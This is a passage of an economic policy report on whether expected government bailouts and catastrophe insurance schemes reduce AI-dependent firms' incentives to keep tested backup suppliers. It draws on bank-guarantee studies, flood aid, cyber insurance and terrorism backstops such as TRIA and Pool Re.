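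Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that this problem affects many kinds of policy. They imagine a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. If people believed that the government would never build dams there, they would live elsewhere. But people know that once enough of them have built houses, the government will protect them. So they build, and the government builds the dams. They stress that this happens even though the policymaker is neither short-sighted nor foolish and makes the best decision available at each point, because people base their own decisions on what they expect the policymaker to do later.

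The Hungarian economist János Kornai described a related problem in the state-owned firms of socialist economies, which he called a soft budget constraint. The state kept covering the firms' losses through subsidies, tax relief and easy credit, so managers had little reason to control costs and instead sought favours from officials. His account suggests that other firms also learn from each rescue what to expect.

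Governments have ways to avoid this problem. In the flood plain, a law against building would work even though a promise not to build dams would not, and the equivalent here would be a rule that certain firms must have a tested backup. Governments can also write their refusal to rescue firms into law, as they have tried to do for failing banks. Kydland and Prescott's other example, patents, shows that such commitments sometimes hold. Once an invention exists, it would be efficient to let everyone copy it, yet governments generally honour patents because they know that otherwise fewer people would invent things.

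However, a firm promise to refuse a rescue is not always best. If the parcel company's closure would cost others more than £100 million, the public would lose less by rescuing it, even though the company would then cancel its backup. A water company's closure is more likely to cost that much than the closure of a parcel company with competitors. The case for requiring precautions by law is stronger for firms like the water company, because everybody knows the government will step in.

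### Why firms may crowd onto the same supplier

Rescues are more likely when many firms fail together. A government is unlikely to design a loan scheme for one food distributor but might for 1,000, since a set-up cost of £20 million would then be £20,000 a firm. Medicare offered advance payments in 2024 when thousands of hospitals and doctors were short of money at once.

An expected rescue could affect which supplier a firm chooses. Suppose the parcel company can use a popular AI supplier or a little-known one, and each has a 5 percent chance a year of a failure that costs the company £100 million. The government would cover 40 percent of everyone's losses if the popular supplier failed, but none if the little-known one did. The company's average yearly loss is £3 million with the popular supplier and £5 million with the other. Even if the little-known supplier's chance of failure were only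 3.5 percent, the company would prefer the popular one, because the other would mean an average yearly loss of £3.5 million.

Economists have studied this mainly in banking. In *Too many to fail*, Acharya and Yorulmazer explain that when only a few banks fail, the surviving banks can buy them. When many fail at once, there are too few buyers, and the regulator finds it best to rescue some or all of them. Banks therefore have a reason to take the same risks as each other. This reason is stronger for small banks, because large ones may expect a rescue based on their size alone.

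Farhi and Tirole (2012) argue in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* that some forms of support, such as cutting interest rates for the whole economy, have large costs that hardly depend on how many banks need help. Policymakers accept those costs only if enough banks are in trouble, so it is "unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles". In their model, banks that can choose how similar their risks are make them as similar as possible.

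Breaking up large banks does not help in this model, because letting many small banks with the same exposure fail does as much damage as letting one large bank fail. The same would apply to small AI-dependent firms that all used the same AI model.

However, a parcel company that uses the little-known supplier can take its rivals' customers if the popular one fails. This incentive is probably stronger for parcel companies than for banks. In the example, a company would prefer the little-known supplier if it expected to gain more than £40 million from each such failure. A government could increase this gain by helping the firms still working to take over those that have stopped. Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007), in *Cash-in-the-market pricing and optimal resolution of bank failures*, favour this kind of policy for banks because it rewards them for being different from one another.

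Firms mostly choose an AI supplier for its quality and price, and often do not know which supplier their competitors use. So an expected rescue is more likely to discourage firms from paying for a second supplier than to make them all choose the same first one.

### Does a firm that expects to survive take more care?

A rescue can also strengthen the company's incentive to spend on safety if it protects the company from dangers it cannot control. Suppose the parcel company makes £10 million a year. If its owners want a 10 percent return, the company is worth £100 million to them. They would lose that value if a failure of the company's own systems closed it. The backup guards against such failures, so cutting their chance by 3 percentage points is worth £3 million a year.

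Suppose there is also a 6 percent chance each year that an outside event, such as a government barring its AI supplier, closes the company however careful it has been. Its future profits are less likely to arrive, so the company is worth only about £62.5 million (£10 million divided by 16 percent). The backup is now worth about £1.9 million, so the owners cancel it. If the government promises to rescue the company from the outside event only, the company's value returns to £100 million and the owners keep the backup, so in this case an expected rescue makes the company more careful.

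Levy Yeyati and Cordella's *Bank Bailouts* (1999) calls this the value effect and shows that it can outweigh moral hazard if a central bank commits in advance to rescuing banks only after certain events, such as a severe economic shock.

Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski (2014), in *Bailouts and Systemic Insurance*, apply a similar idea to banks whose failures can spread to one another. They compare such a bank to a passenger on a plane that is likely to crash, who has little reason to watch his cholesterol. In their model, a greater chance of rescue makes a bank more careful if the risk that another bank's failure brings it down is larger than the share of profit its owners keep when their own bank fails and is rescued. If the other bank has a 10 percent chance of failing and its failure would spread half the time, that risk is 5 percent, so the owners must keep less than 5 percent of the profit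 they would have made for the greater chance of rescue to make their bank more careful.

That is a demanding condition, and Dell'Ariccia and Ratnovski warn against using their result to play down moral hazard. They also find that banks do less to protect themselves from other banks' failures when they expect a rescue. Their main result holds only if such protection is expensive anyway.

For AI-dependent firms, the argument therefore depends largely on how cheaply and quickly they could arrange a backup. A firm that could switch suppliers for £100,000 a year cannot reasonably claim that an outage was beyond its control, but a hospital that needs a year to test a replacement has a much better case. Firms also affect how long they stay closed, as Delta's slow recovery from the CrowdStrike update suggests. A government could allow for this by paying a fixed amount for each day that the supplier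 is down, whatever the firm loses. A firm that recovered quickly would keep any payment above its losses, although the state would also pay some firms that had lost little.

Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, whose model Trout discusses, find that a firm close to running out of money takes more care if the main threat to its survival is an accident, but less if the main threat is weak profits, because spending on safety brings bankruptcy closer. A distributor making £50,000 a week might neglect its backup for this reason without thinking about a rescue.

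### The managers who make the decision

The arithmetic above assumes that owners decide what to spend on safety, but managers usually do, and a rescue of the firm does not insure managers who lose their jobs. Suppose the parcel company's chief executive would be dismissed after any stoppage and lose £1 million in pay. The backup cuts her chance of dismissal by 3 percentage points, which is worth £30,000 a year to her. If paying for the backup reduces her bonus by £20,000, she will still want it, even when an expected rescue would make the owners prefer to cancel it.

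But if the rescue also let her keep her job after half of all stoppages, the backup would be worth only £15,000 to her and she would have a reason to cancel it. Whether a rescued firm keeps its managers may therefore affect safety as much as the amount of money it receives.

Managers may also neglect safety for reasons unrelated to rescue. Trout cites research showing that they often stay in their jobs for only a few years and must satisfy investors every quarter, which makes it hard to hold them accountable for preventing rare disasters. A chief executive who plans to leave in two years gains little from training staff whose skills the company may need in ten years.

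## What do studies of banks, disasters and insurance show?

Economists have looked for moral hazard mostly in banking, where rescues are common and lenders keep detailed records. Most bank studies find that an expected rescue leads to riskier lending, but researchers who studied the same German reform reached opposite conclusions. Aid after floods has slightly changed how much insurance American households buy. The evidence on whether insurers make their customers safer consists mainly of case histories. None of these studies measured how firms prepare for an AI failure.

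### Germany withdraws a guarantee

A crisis has often already begun when governments promise to support banks, which makes it hard to tell whether a bank's behavior reflects the promise or the crisis. Germany provides a cleaner test because it agreed to end a guarantee when there was no banking crisis. Until 2001 the state guaranteed the debts of the savings banks, small lenders that local governments own. Private banks complained that this was unfair, and in July 2001 Germany agreed with the European Commission to phase out the guarantee.

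*The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2012) followed 452 savings banks and 87,702 of their business customers from 1996 to 2006. It calculated each customer's credit score from the customer's accounts instead of relying on the banks' own ratings. After the decision, the average customer's score was 7.7 percent higher, meaning safer, and the average loan was 17.5 percent smaller. The banks also charged their customers 0.88 percentage points more interest, even though these customers were less likely to default. Much of the improvement in credit scores came from turning away risky new applicants.

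Two further results suggest that the guarantee was responsible. Savings banks with the riskiest customers before 2001 changed the most. Their average score rose by 0.29 points, compared with 0.08 at the safer ones. The extra yield that investors demanded on savings banks' bonds, compared with government debt, also rose from 0.45 to 0.51 percentage points within weeks of the decision, while the yield on other banks' bonds hardly changed.

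The weakest part of the study is the comparison with 877 other German banks. Savings banks moved further from insolvency after 2001 and the other banks moved closer to it, but more than half of the relative change came from the other banks getting worse. Germany had a recession in 2002 and 2003, and the other banks may have suffered more from it for reasons unrelated to the guarantee. The guarantee also ended gradually. The banks it covered could still issue guaranteed debt until July 2005 if it fell due by the end of 2015, so the study mostly shows how banks behaved when they knew the guarantee was ending.

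### The same reform with the opposite result

The reform also applied to the Landesbanken, larger regional banks that the German states and the savings banks own together. *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives* (Fischer, Hainz and colleagues, 2014) examines 1,578 large loans to German companies between 1997 and 2008, about a quarter of them arranged by a Landesbank. Before July 2001, the Landesbanken's borrowers were about as risky as those of other banks. Afterwards, the Landesbanken's borrowers were clearly riskier, and the Landesbanken charged them less than other banks would have. The change was greatest at the Landesbanken whose credit ratings stood to fall the most.

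This fits the value effect, because losing the guarantee cuts a bank's future profits. Lenders would normally respond by watching the bank more closely, but the Landesbanken could keep borrowing with the guarantee until 2005. They issued large amounts of guaranteed bonds, which gave them plenty of cheap money to lend. Fischer and colleagues conclude that governments should not allow long transition periods when they withdraw a guarantee.

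The sample includes only eight Landesbanken, and these banks kept some protection. They were still large and state-owned, so lenders could reasonably expect the government to save them.

The savings banks had the same four years' notice, and Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler find that they became more careful. One possible reason is that they get most of their money from depositors, so they had less need to issue a last round of guaranteed bonds. But Körner and Schnabel (2013), in *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline*, find that the savings banks took more risk as well. In their account, the Landesbanken passed on some of their higher borrowing costs to the savings banks, which then had less future profit to protect. Even the cleanest experiment in this field therefore does not settle whether removing guarantees makes banks more or less careful.

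Ownership may explain some of the disagreement between studies. Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel (2011), in *Competition, Risk-Shifting, and Public Bail-out Policies*, studied a large sample of banks from OECD countries. They found no evidence that guarantees make the protected banks take more risk, except where the state owns them outright, but found that guarantees strongly increase risk-taking by those banks' competitors. Most AI-dependent firms are privately owned, so the effect on competitors may matter more than the effect on the protected firms. A parcel company that expects a rescue can cancel its backup and cut its prices, and a rival that expects no rescue may have to cancel its own backup to match those prices.

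### Expecting a rescue and receiving one

A different approach is to estimate how likely each bank thinks a rescue is. Dam and Koetter (2011), in *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard*, did this for all 3,517 German banks from 1995 to 2006. They first used the banks that got into trouble to work out what made a rescue more likely. Rescues were less common around state elections, for example, and more common in states that had rescued many banks before. They used these patterns to estimate every bank's chance of rescue, including the healthy ones, and then checked whether banks with a higher chance got into trouble more often.

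The published version of *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard* (Dam and Koetter, 2012) compares banks with a fairly low chance of rescue to banks whose chance is two standard deviations higher. The yearly probability of official distress rises by about two-fifths, from 6.6 percent to 9.4 percent. In the 2011 version, a gap of this size was the difference between about a 38 percent chance of rescue and about an 89 percent chance. Few AI-dependent firms could be nearly that confident of help.

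The method assumes that elections and past rescues affect banks' risk only by changing the chance of rescue, which is hard to prove. The measure of distress is also a problem, because the central bank recorded a bank as distressed when it received new capital or had to merge with another bank. A region that rescued banks more readily could therefore show more distress even if its banks were no riskier. The researchers got similar results with other measures, such as the share of bad loans, but found no effect on banks' core capital. The rescue money came from the banking industry's own funds, whose managers may be stricter than a minister facing job losses.

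Supervisors sometimes warned a bank, restricted its business, fined it or removed its managers. Warnings had no effect on the link between expecting a rescue and taking risks. Only measures aimed directly at managers, and to a lesser extent fines, weakened it. This is the most useful result for designing a rescue, and it fits the earlier point that a chief executive who would lose her job after a stoppage still has a reason to pay for the backup.

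Banks may become more careful after a rescue on strict terms, even though expecting a rescue can make banks in general less careful. Berger, Bouwman, Kick and Schaeck studied German banks that had to accept new capital and found that they generally took less risk afterwards. The injections went to the weakest 7 percent of banks, which were put under close watch.

### American banks after the 2008 crisis

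In the United States, government help sent the opposite signal, because the government aimed it at banks it considered sound. From October 2008 the Treasury invested $205 billion in 707 financial firms. In *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios*, Duchin and Sosyura (2012) used listed banks' filings to find out which had applied and what came of their applications. Of the 521 banks in their sample, 416 applied, 329 won approval and 278 took the money.

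One study compared banks approved for government aid with similar banks that the government had turned down. After approval, the approved banks' rate of granting mortgages that were large relative to the applicant's income rose by 4.9 percentage points compared with the rejected banks. They also bought riskier securities. Their capital ratio improved by 13.6 percent relative to the rejected banks, mostly because of the public money, but their estimated risk of default rose by 21.4 percent. Regulators' capital ratios did not reflect the added risk because the banks chose riskier assets within the same regulatory category. A government that made help conditional on having a second AI supplier could face the same problem, since a firm could sign a contract with a backup supplier and never test the backup.

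The 51 banks that won approval but never took the money increased their risk about as much as the banks that took it, which suggests that the approval itself caused the increase. Approval showed a bank and its lenders that the government wanted it to survive. Jaguar Land Rover's guaranteed loan also went undrawn, but if firms react as these banks did, the offer could still affect how much care the company and others like it take.

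The main weakness is that the government did not choose banks at random. It may have approved banks that were going to become riskier anyway, and rejection itself may have made other banks more cautious. Either would exaggerate the effect of approval. To isolate that effect, Duchin and Sosyura matched banks with similar finances and used the banks' links to politicians on the relevant congressional committees, and the results held. However, the results cover only about two years after a severe crisis.

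Other work on American banks mostly agrees. In a smaller study, Black and Hazelwood compared 29 rescued banks with 28 others and found an increase in risky lending only at large and medium-sized banks. According to Esade's *Risky business*, Del Viva and colleagues used data from 1980 to 2014 and found that bailouts encourage banks to take risks, so that their shares begin to resemble lottery tickets.

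### Flood aid and flood insurance

Floods resemble cyberattacks and AI outages more closely than bad loans do, because the victim does not choose the event but can choose how much insurance to buy. There is also a lot of data on floods. They account for nearly two-thirds of presidential disaster declarations in the US, according to a brief from the Wharton business school (2015). The federal programme that issues most American flood policies records what households buy.

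After a declared disaster, households can receive grants from the federal emergency agency, FEMA, or low-interest loans from the Small Business Administration, which also lends to homeowners. *Does federal disaster assistance crowd out flood insurance?* (Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky, 2018) combines records of both with flood insurance purchases from 2000 to 2011. Because a bad flood brings more aid and also frightens people into buying insurance, the study uses statistical methods designed to separate the effect of the aid from that of the flood. Households in places that received grants bought less cover the following year, although the number of households with a policy did not fall. The loans had no detectable effect.

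The reduction in cover was small for most households. R Street Institute's *Wharton study finds disaster aid displaces property insurance* reports an earlier analysis of Florida by the same researchers, in which each additional $1,000 in a postal area's average grant cut the average household's cover by up to $6,000. That is at most about 2.4 percent of the $250,000 maximum for a house under the federal programme.

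Several studies find that aid increases insurance, largely because the law requires many recipients to buy it. *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities?* estimates that a hurricane raises flood insurance purchases by 7.2 percent the following year. Excluding policies that households had to buy in return for aid, the increase is 1.5 percent. The effect of the hurricane itself disappears within three years.

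*Role of Post-Disaster Federal Payouts on Flood Insurance in the US* similarly finds 5.2 percent more policies in a county the year after a federal payout. The total value insured rose 4.6 percent, so the average policy became slightly smaller. This agrees with the finding that grants lead people to buy less cover rather than none.

Aid seems to do more harm when it does not oblige households to insure. Davlasheridze and Miao (2019) found that larger federal grants for clearing debris and repairing public infrastructure, which do not go to households, reduced the share of households with flood insurance in a county. People may feel safer when the government has repaired the roads and drains, or may expect it to look after them too.

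Even grants to households can sometimes strengthen the incentive to insure. In a model by Hoch (2026), a homeowner whose house is destroyed may stop paying the mortgage, which works as crude insurance at the bank's expense. A rebuilding grant makes it more attractive to keep the house, and so to insure it. A firm is in a similar position if its owners would abandon it after a long stoppage.

The most relevant result for loan guarantees is the difference between grants and loans. A household that borrows still bears the loss, like the parcel company that kept its backup when the state offered a properly priced loan. But the flood evidence does not show that every guaranteed loan is harmless. Disaster loans to homeowners are modest and most people never think about them beforehand, whereas the finance director of a large firm would notice a £1.5 billion guarantee.

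### Have cyber insurers made their customers safer?

Private insurance also makes customers less careful unless the insurer acts to prevent it. In a 2025 paper, Trout argues that insurance is likely to reduce harm overall only if the customer was taking too little care beforehand and the insurer has both the means and the motive to correct this. A firm might take too little care because it could not pay for the damage, because its managers are overconfident, or because it expects a government rescue. A premium based on the firm's risk makes it pay each year for losses it would otherwise ignore.

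Insurers have had some clear successes in improving safety. American insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment, and car insurers pay for a research institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes. Trout and colleagues also credit a project that pooled medical malpractice claims with helping to sharply reduce deaths. In each case insurers learned from frequent accidents with similar causes, whereas failures of a shared AI supplier are rare and may each have a different cause.

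Because judgment-proof firms have little reason to insure, Trout argues that governments would have to require insurance. He cites Judson Boomhower's study of oil and gas drilling as evidence that such a rule can improve outcomes. But most of his argument comes from economic theory, and he does not try to estimate the size of the benefits. His argument is also mainly about harm to others. He thinks moral hazard is usually weaker when a policy covers the policyholder's own losses, because money does not make up for all of them. For example, a distributor insured against stoppages would still lose restaurants to its rivals.

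Cyber insurance is the closest test, and its record is disputed. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, draw on cybersecurity to warn against relying on insurers to make AI safe. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, which they wrote earlier with Daniel Woods, uses interviews with lawyers, investigators and insurers to examine what happens after a breach. Lawyers often run the response, and they discourage written reports on what went wrong because an opponent might obtain them in court. The victim and its insurer then learn less about how to prevent the next attack. Critics of regulation by insurance also point to insurers who charged too little to win customers, or who settled for box-ticking.

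The main evidence on the other side is the spread of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making it standard in the 2010s. The attack on Change Healthcare showed that the precaution is valuable. But software companies and regulators were promoting it at the same time, so its spread does not show how much insurers contributed.

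A convincing study would compare the number of attacks on similar firms that did and did not face an insurer's security requirements. Simply comparing insured and uninsured firms would not work, because careful firms and firms that expect an attack may both be more likely to buy insurance. Insured firms may also report more incidents, because they have to tell the insurer about an incident to make a claim.

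Insurers may know even less about AI than they did about cybersecurity. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, but if underwriters overestimate their customers' precautions, they cannot reward the firms that take them.

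US terrorism insurance provides limited evidence on moral hazard. The Treasury certified no attacks under the federal scheme in its first twenty years, so there are no claims to show whether insured buildings were less well protected. Owners also have strong reasons to protect the people inside, whoever would pay for damage to the building. Moral hazard is more likely among the insurers. The government does not charge them in advance for its share of the risk, so they have less reason to avoid covering many buildings in the same district. An insurer with free public reinsurance for AI failures might likewise insure thousands of customers of the same AI supplier.

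### How could one tell whether the Jaguar Land Rover guarantee had an effect?

The share of British firms that bought cyber insurance in 2026 would not by itself show whether the guarantee that followed the attack on Jaguar Land Rover discouraged firms from buying it. The attack probably gave firms a reason to buy more insurance, while the guarantee probably gave some of them a reason to buy less. Even if purchases rose, they might have risen more without the guarantee.

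A better test would compare firms that could hope for similar help with firms that could not. Large exporters with many small suppliers resemble Jaguar Land Rover, while large retailers resemble Marks & Spencer and the Co-op, which got no such help. Suppose both groups had average cover of £50 million before the attack on Jaguar Land Rover, and a year later the retailers have £65 million and the exporters £55 million. If cover would otherwise have grown equally in both groups, the guarantee left the average exporter with £10 million less cover than it would have had. Retailers might also have bought more because Marks & Spencer and the Co-op had just been attacked, so researchers would need to check the result against manufacturers in countries such as Germany or France.

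The data would have to include the amount of cover and the retention. The UK government's annual Cyber Security Breaches Survey asks firms whether they have cyber insurance, but every firm in the example is insured throughout, so the answers would show no effect. Brokers and insurers hold the figures on cover and retention, as well as the security questionnaires that firms complete when they renew a policy. Those questionnaires could show whether a firm had stopped testing its backups.

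For AI-dependent firms, the most useful figures would be how long each could operate without its main model and when it last tested this. The Bank of England and the FCA already ask financial firms how many of their important systems come from outside suppliers. If they also asked about tested replacements now, they would have a baseline for comparison after the first rescue.

### How well do the comparisons fit?

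| Evidence | How well the direction carries over to AI-dependent firms | How well the size carries over | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank guarantees and rescues | Fairly well | Badly | Banks earn more by taking more risk and have little of their own money at stake |
| Flood grants and loans | Fairly well for insurance, less well for other precautions | Badly | Households plan less than firms and often have to insure |
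| Cyber insurance | Well | Unknown | Hardly any of the evidence separates the insurer's effect from other causes |
| Terrorism cover | Uncertain | Unknown | No claims in the first twenty years |

Of the three, banks are the least similar to AI-dependent firms. German savings banks had about €4.30 of capital for every €100 of assets before 2001, so others would have borne most of any large loss. A bank can also take on more risk any day by approving a risky loan, and it earns extra interest until the borrower defaults. The most a parcel company can gain by being careless is the £2 million a year it saves by canceling its backup. The bank studies therefore probably overstate how much an expected rescue would change an ordinary firm's behavior.

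Regulators examine banks regularly and can remove their managers, but nobody examines whether a food distributor can still plan its routes by hand. An ordinary firm is less tempted to neglect its precautions than a bank is to make risky loans, but people are also less likely to notice if it does.

A manufacturer chooses its defences, its insurance and how quickly it could restart after an attack. The flood studies cover only the choice of insurance. Insurers and governments should find AI suppliers' failures somewhat easier to deal with than attacks, because an outage does not adapt to a firm's defences as a criminal does. A firm that has shown it can switch suppliers within a day should still be able to do so until its systems or either supplier's model changes.

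## How do government catastrophe schemes work, and could one cover AI losses?

A government catastrophe scheme leaves ordinary losses to private insurers and takes on part of the very large ones. The United States has had such a scheme for nuclear accidents since 1957 and for terrorism since 2002, and the UK has had one for terrorism since 1993. None of them would help the food distributor if its AI supplier broke down. Insurance specialists and think tanks have proposed new schemes for AI, but these would mostly compensate people harmed by AI and do little for firms that have to stop work when their AI fails.

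### American terrorism insurance

Before September 2001, American commercial insurance policies generally did not exclude terrorism. The Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026) puts the insured losses from that month's attacks at about $59 billion in 2024 prices, and says reinsurers paid two-thirds of them. Insurers and reinsurers then began to exclude terrorism, and in 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. The act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover in most kinds of commercial property and liability insurance, on much the same terms as their cover for other causes of loss. Customers can refuse the cover, and the act does not set its price.

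In return, the government shares the losses from attacks that the Treasury secretary certifies as acts of terrorism. A certified attack must be violent or dangerous to life, property or infrastructure, cause damage in the United States, and be part of an effort to coerce the public or the government. Insured losses from certified attacks must also pass $200 million in the year, a threshold called the trigger. Each insurer then bears a retention equal to 20 percent of the premiums it earned the year before from the kinds of insurance the scheme covers. The government pays 80 percent of the insurer's losses above the retention, and the insurer pays the rest. Once insured losses for the year reach $100 billion, neither has to pay more, and policyholders bear any further losses.

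Suppose an insurer earned $1 billion of eligible premiums last year and owes $700 million in claims after a certified attack. Its retention is $200 million. The government pays 80 percent of the other $500 million, which is $400 million, so the insurer bears $300 million of the loss. A small insurer can lose much more relative to its premiums. Suppose it earned $100 million of premiums and is the only insurer with claims, which come to $150 million. Its retention is only $20 million, but the government pays nothing because the total is below the trigger.

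If insured losses are below a threshold that the Treasury recalculates each year ($58.7 billion for 2026), it must then collect 140 percent of what it paid, which is $560 million in the first example. The money comes from a surcharge on every policy of the eligible kinds, including those of customers who refused terrorism cover. Insurers earned $327 billion of eligible premiums in 2025, so collecting the $560 million in one year would add about 17 cents to each $100 of premium.

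For most attacks, the scheme works like a loan to the affected insurers that all commercial policyholders repay. Taxpayers would bear a lasting loss only if an attack cost insurers about as much as those of September 2001, or more. That threshold strongly affects how much taxpayers could lose. *Terrorism Risk Insurance Act* (Naamane, 2025), a statement to Congress from its audit office, the GAO, describes a $50 billion attack under the rules of 2014, when the threshold was $27.5 billion. Taxpayers would have been left with $23 billion of the cost. Raising the threshold to $35 billion would have cut that to $15 billion. Achieving a similar saving through the retention would have required raising it from 20 percent to more than 35 percent.

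### Pool Re

The UK government charges in advance for backing terrorism insurance. After the IRA's 1992 bombing of the Baltic Exchange in London and other attacks, many insurers stopped covering terrorist damage to commercial property. The government and insurers set up Pool Re in 1993. Insurers that join bear the first part of any loss and pay Pool Re premiums to cover the rest.

The OBR, the UK's fiscal watchdog, used Treasury data from March 2022 to report that Pool Re had £6.9 billion of reserves, £2.5 billion of private reinsurance and a £1.4 billion buffer built up through its payments to the Treasury. These covered losses above the insurers' own share. Including that share, the scheme could absorb about £11 billion, and the Treasury had promised to cover anything beyond that without limit. A £15 billion attack would therefore have required about £4 billion of new public money.

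In exchange for this guarantee, Pool Re gives the Treasury about half of its premiums and about a quarter of its investment returns. By 2022 it had paid more than £1.25 billion for 17 attacks and had never called on the guarantee.

A new pool for AI failures would start without reserves. If it saved £250 million a year, it would need 28 years to collect £7 billion, and the state would bear almost all the losses from a large failure in the first few years. The OBR gives a similar warning about cyber risk, since Pool Re had nearly 30 years to save but a major cyberattack might come much sooner.

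Since 2018, Pool Re has covered terrorist cyberattacks, but only if they cause physical damage. If terrorists hacked the cooling system in the distributor's warehouse and started a fire, Pool Re would cover the insurer's claim for the damage and the lost trade. Pool Re would not cover the lost trade if they shut down the model that orders the food without causing any physical damage.

### The Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power

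The American nuclear scheme collects most of its money after an accident. Each operator of a large reactor buys about $500 million of private insurance. If the public's losses from an accident exceed that, all the operators must contribute to a second layer of about $13 billion, or more than $100 million per reactor. Every operator therefore has a reason to care how safely the others run their plants.

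For large power reactors, the act does not commit the federal government to pay any particular amount, although Trout and colleagues and CSIS both describe the government as the third layer. The operator's liability stops at the top of the second layer. For losses above that, Congress promises to review the accident and take whatever action it decides is necessary to compensate the public in full. Victims would have to wait for a new law, and a future Congress could decide to pay them less than they lost.

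In 1957 the government promised to pay up to $500 million above the private insurance then available. The second layer later replaced this promise for large reactors, but the government still indemnifies the Energy Department's contractors and some small reactors. A legislator copying the nuclear scheme for AI would therefore have to choose between a federal promise to pay up to a fixed sum, as in 1957, and today's cap on liability with a promise to consider what to do about losses above it.

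The Price-Anderson Act compensates the public but does not cover an operator whose own plant is damaged or cannot sell power. Operators insure against those losses through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which they own together and which pays members for damaged plants and long outages. This is closer to what AI-dependent firms need, but an accident at one reactor rarely stops the others, whereas members that relied on the same AI supplier would all claim in the same week if it failed.

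### Why terrorism cover fits cyber losses badly

The American scheme has applied to many cyber policies since 2016. Insurers earned $5.7 billion of premiums on such policies in 2025. But the Treasury can reimburse losses only from a certified act of terrorism, and Naamane gives three reasons why a cyberattack may not qualify:

- Stealing data or disrupting a computer system may not count as violent or dangerous to life, property or infrastructure.
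- Many attackers want money and have no wish to coerce the public or change government policy.
- The damage may occur outside the United States, for example on an American company's server abroad.

Recent cyberattacks would probably not have met these tests. The criminals who attacked Change Healthcare wanted a ransom, and the NotPetya malware was aimed at Ukraine. Neither the CrowdStrike failure nor an ordinary fault at an AI supplier would qualify, because neither is an attack.

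An attack on data centres would fit better. In 2026 the Federal Insurance Office asked insurers to estimate their losses if terrorists attacked data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, both physically and digitally. The estimates totalled about $14.6 billion, nearly nine-tenths of it from cyber policies. The government would have paid about $4.8 billion and then had to recover 140 percent of that, or $6.8 billion, from policyholders. Customers of an AI model running in those data centres might be among those with claims.

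Even if an attack is certified as terrorism, the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act would not help a firm whose policy excludes the loss. The act requires insurers to cover terrorism on much the same terms as other causes, so an insurer that always excludes the failure of an outside AI supplier can also exclude it when terrorists cause it. Insurers already do this with nuclear, biological and chemical losses. A scheme that copied this rule for AI would reimburse insurers only for losses they had chosen to cover, and specialists advise them to exclude the failure of a shared AI supplier.

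### The debate over a public cyber reinsurer

In 2022 the GAO recommended that the Federal Insurance Office and the government's cybersecurity agency jointly assess whether catastrophic cyberattacks on critical infrastructure called for a federal insurance response, and both agreed with the recommendation. In 2024 the Treasury decided to look further into what form a response might take, but as of April 2025 it had no timetable for finishing. According to the Treasury's June 2026 report, this work is continuing. The report concludes that the terrorism scheme remains necessary, because private insurers still cannot absorb the risk, and that catastrophic cyber losses need further evaluation.

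Organisations that sent the Treasury comments for that report disagreed about cyber risk. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, wants a separate federal reinsurer for it. The think tank argues that most cyberattacks on American companies could not count as terrorism, and that private insurers will take too long to solve the problem of losses piling up across many customers. A mutual insurer for energy companies also supports a separate scheme. The association of state insurance regulators replied that cyber cover was not broadly unavailable the way terrorism cover was after 2001.

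Both may be right, since the regulators are describing ordinary cyber policies and the think tank is concerned with a single event that hits many policyholders.

Congress has meanwhile concentrated on renewing the terrorism scheme, which expires at the end of 2027. Insurers want an early decision because policies they sell during 2027 will run into 2028. The House bill would extend the scheme to 2034 and tighten the deadlines for certifying an attack (Recamara, 2026, *APCIA backs House action on seven-year TRIA reauthorization*). The Senate passed its version on 28 September 2026 (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). Both chambers have approved a seven-year extension, but they differ on key thresholds (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). The House has scheduled a further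 vote on terrorism insurance for the second week of December, according to Newsroom America. Neither bill, as introduced, would have covered cyberattacks that are not terrorism.

*MPs urge expansion of government reinsurance schemes as cyber threats rise* (Wells, 2025) reports that the UK House of Commons Business and Trade Committee wanted ministers to urgently consider widening schemes such as Pool Re, particularly to deal with cyber threats. Pool Re pays only for attacks that the Treasury certifies as terrorism, and the committee noted that hostile states may use terrorists and criminals as proxies. The committee also warned that public money should not replace an effective market.

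In April, Treasury minister Rigby (2026) told Parliament in a written answer, *Cybercrime*, that the government had no plans for a mutual or pooled cyber scheme "at this time". She reasoned that British insurers already offer cyber cover widely. That is true of ordinary cyber policies, but not of cover against the failure of a shared AI supplier.

### Proposals for AI

In 2024 Trout proposed that the US government insure AI developers directly against disasters too large for private insurers. Any company training a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. The fee would depend on the run's computing power and the results of a survey of experts. The survey would reward answers that proved more common than respondents had predicted, which under certain assumptions makes honesty the best strategy if most others are honest too.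 The government could also ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee. The fees would help pay for safety research.

Trout concedes that the survey method needs more testing. A bigger problem for AI-dependent firms is that a fee on training runs has little to do with outages. The failures of September 2026 involved a data centre and a routing error. A developer that trained its models cautiously but ran an unreliable service would pay a low fee.

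The July 2026 industry report by Trout and colleagues proposes several layers of private cover before government support. Ordinary insurers would pay first. AI developers would in effect insure one another through a mutual, an insurer they owned together. Investors could buy catastrophe bonds, which pay high interest but lose some or all of their value if a defined disaster happens. The government would take losses beyond what these could bear. The report estimates that private markets could manage catastrophes up to the low tens of billions of dollars, though with some strain.

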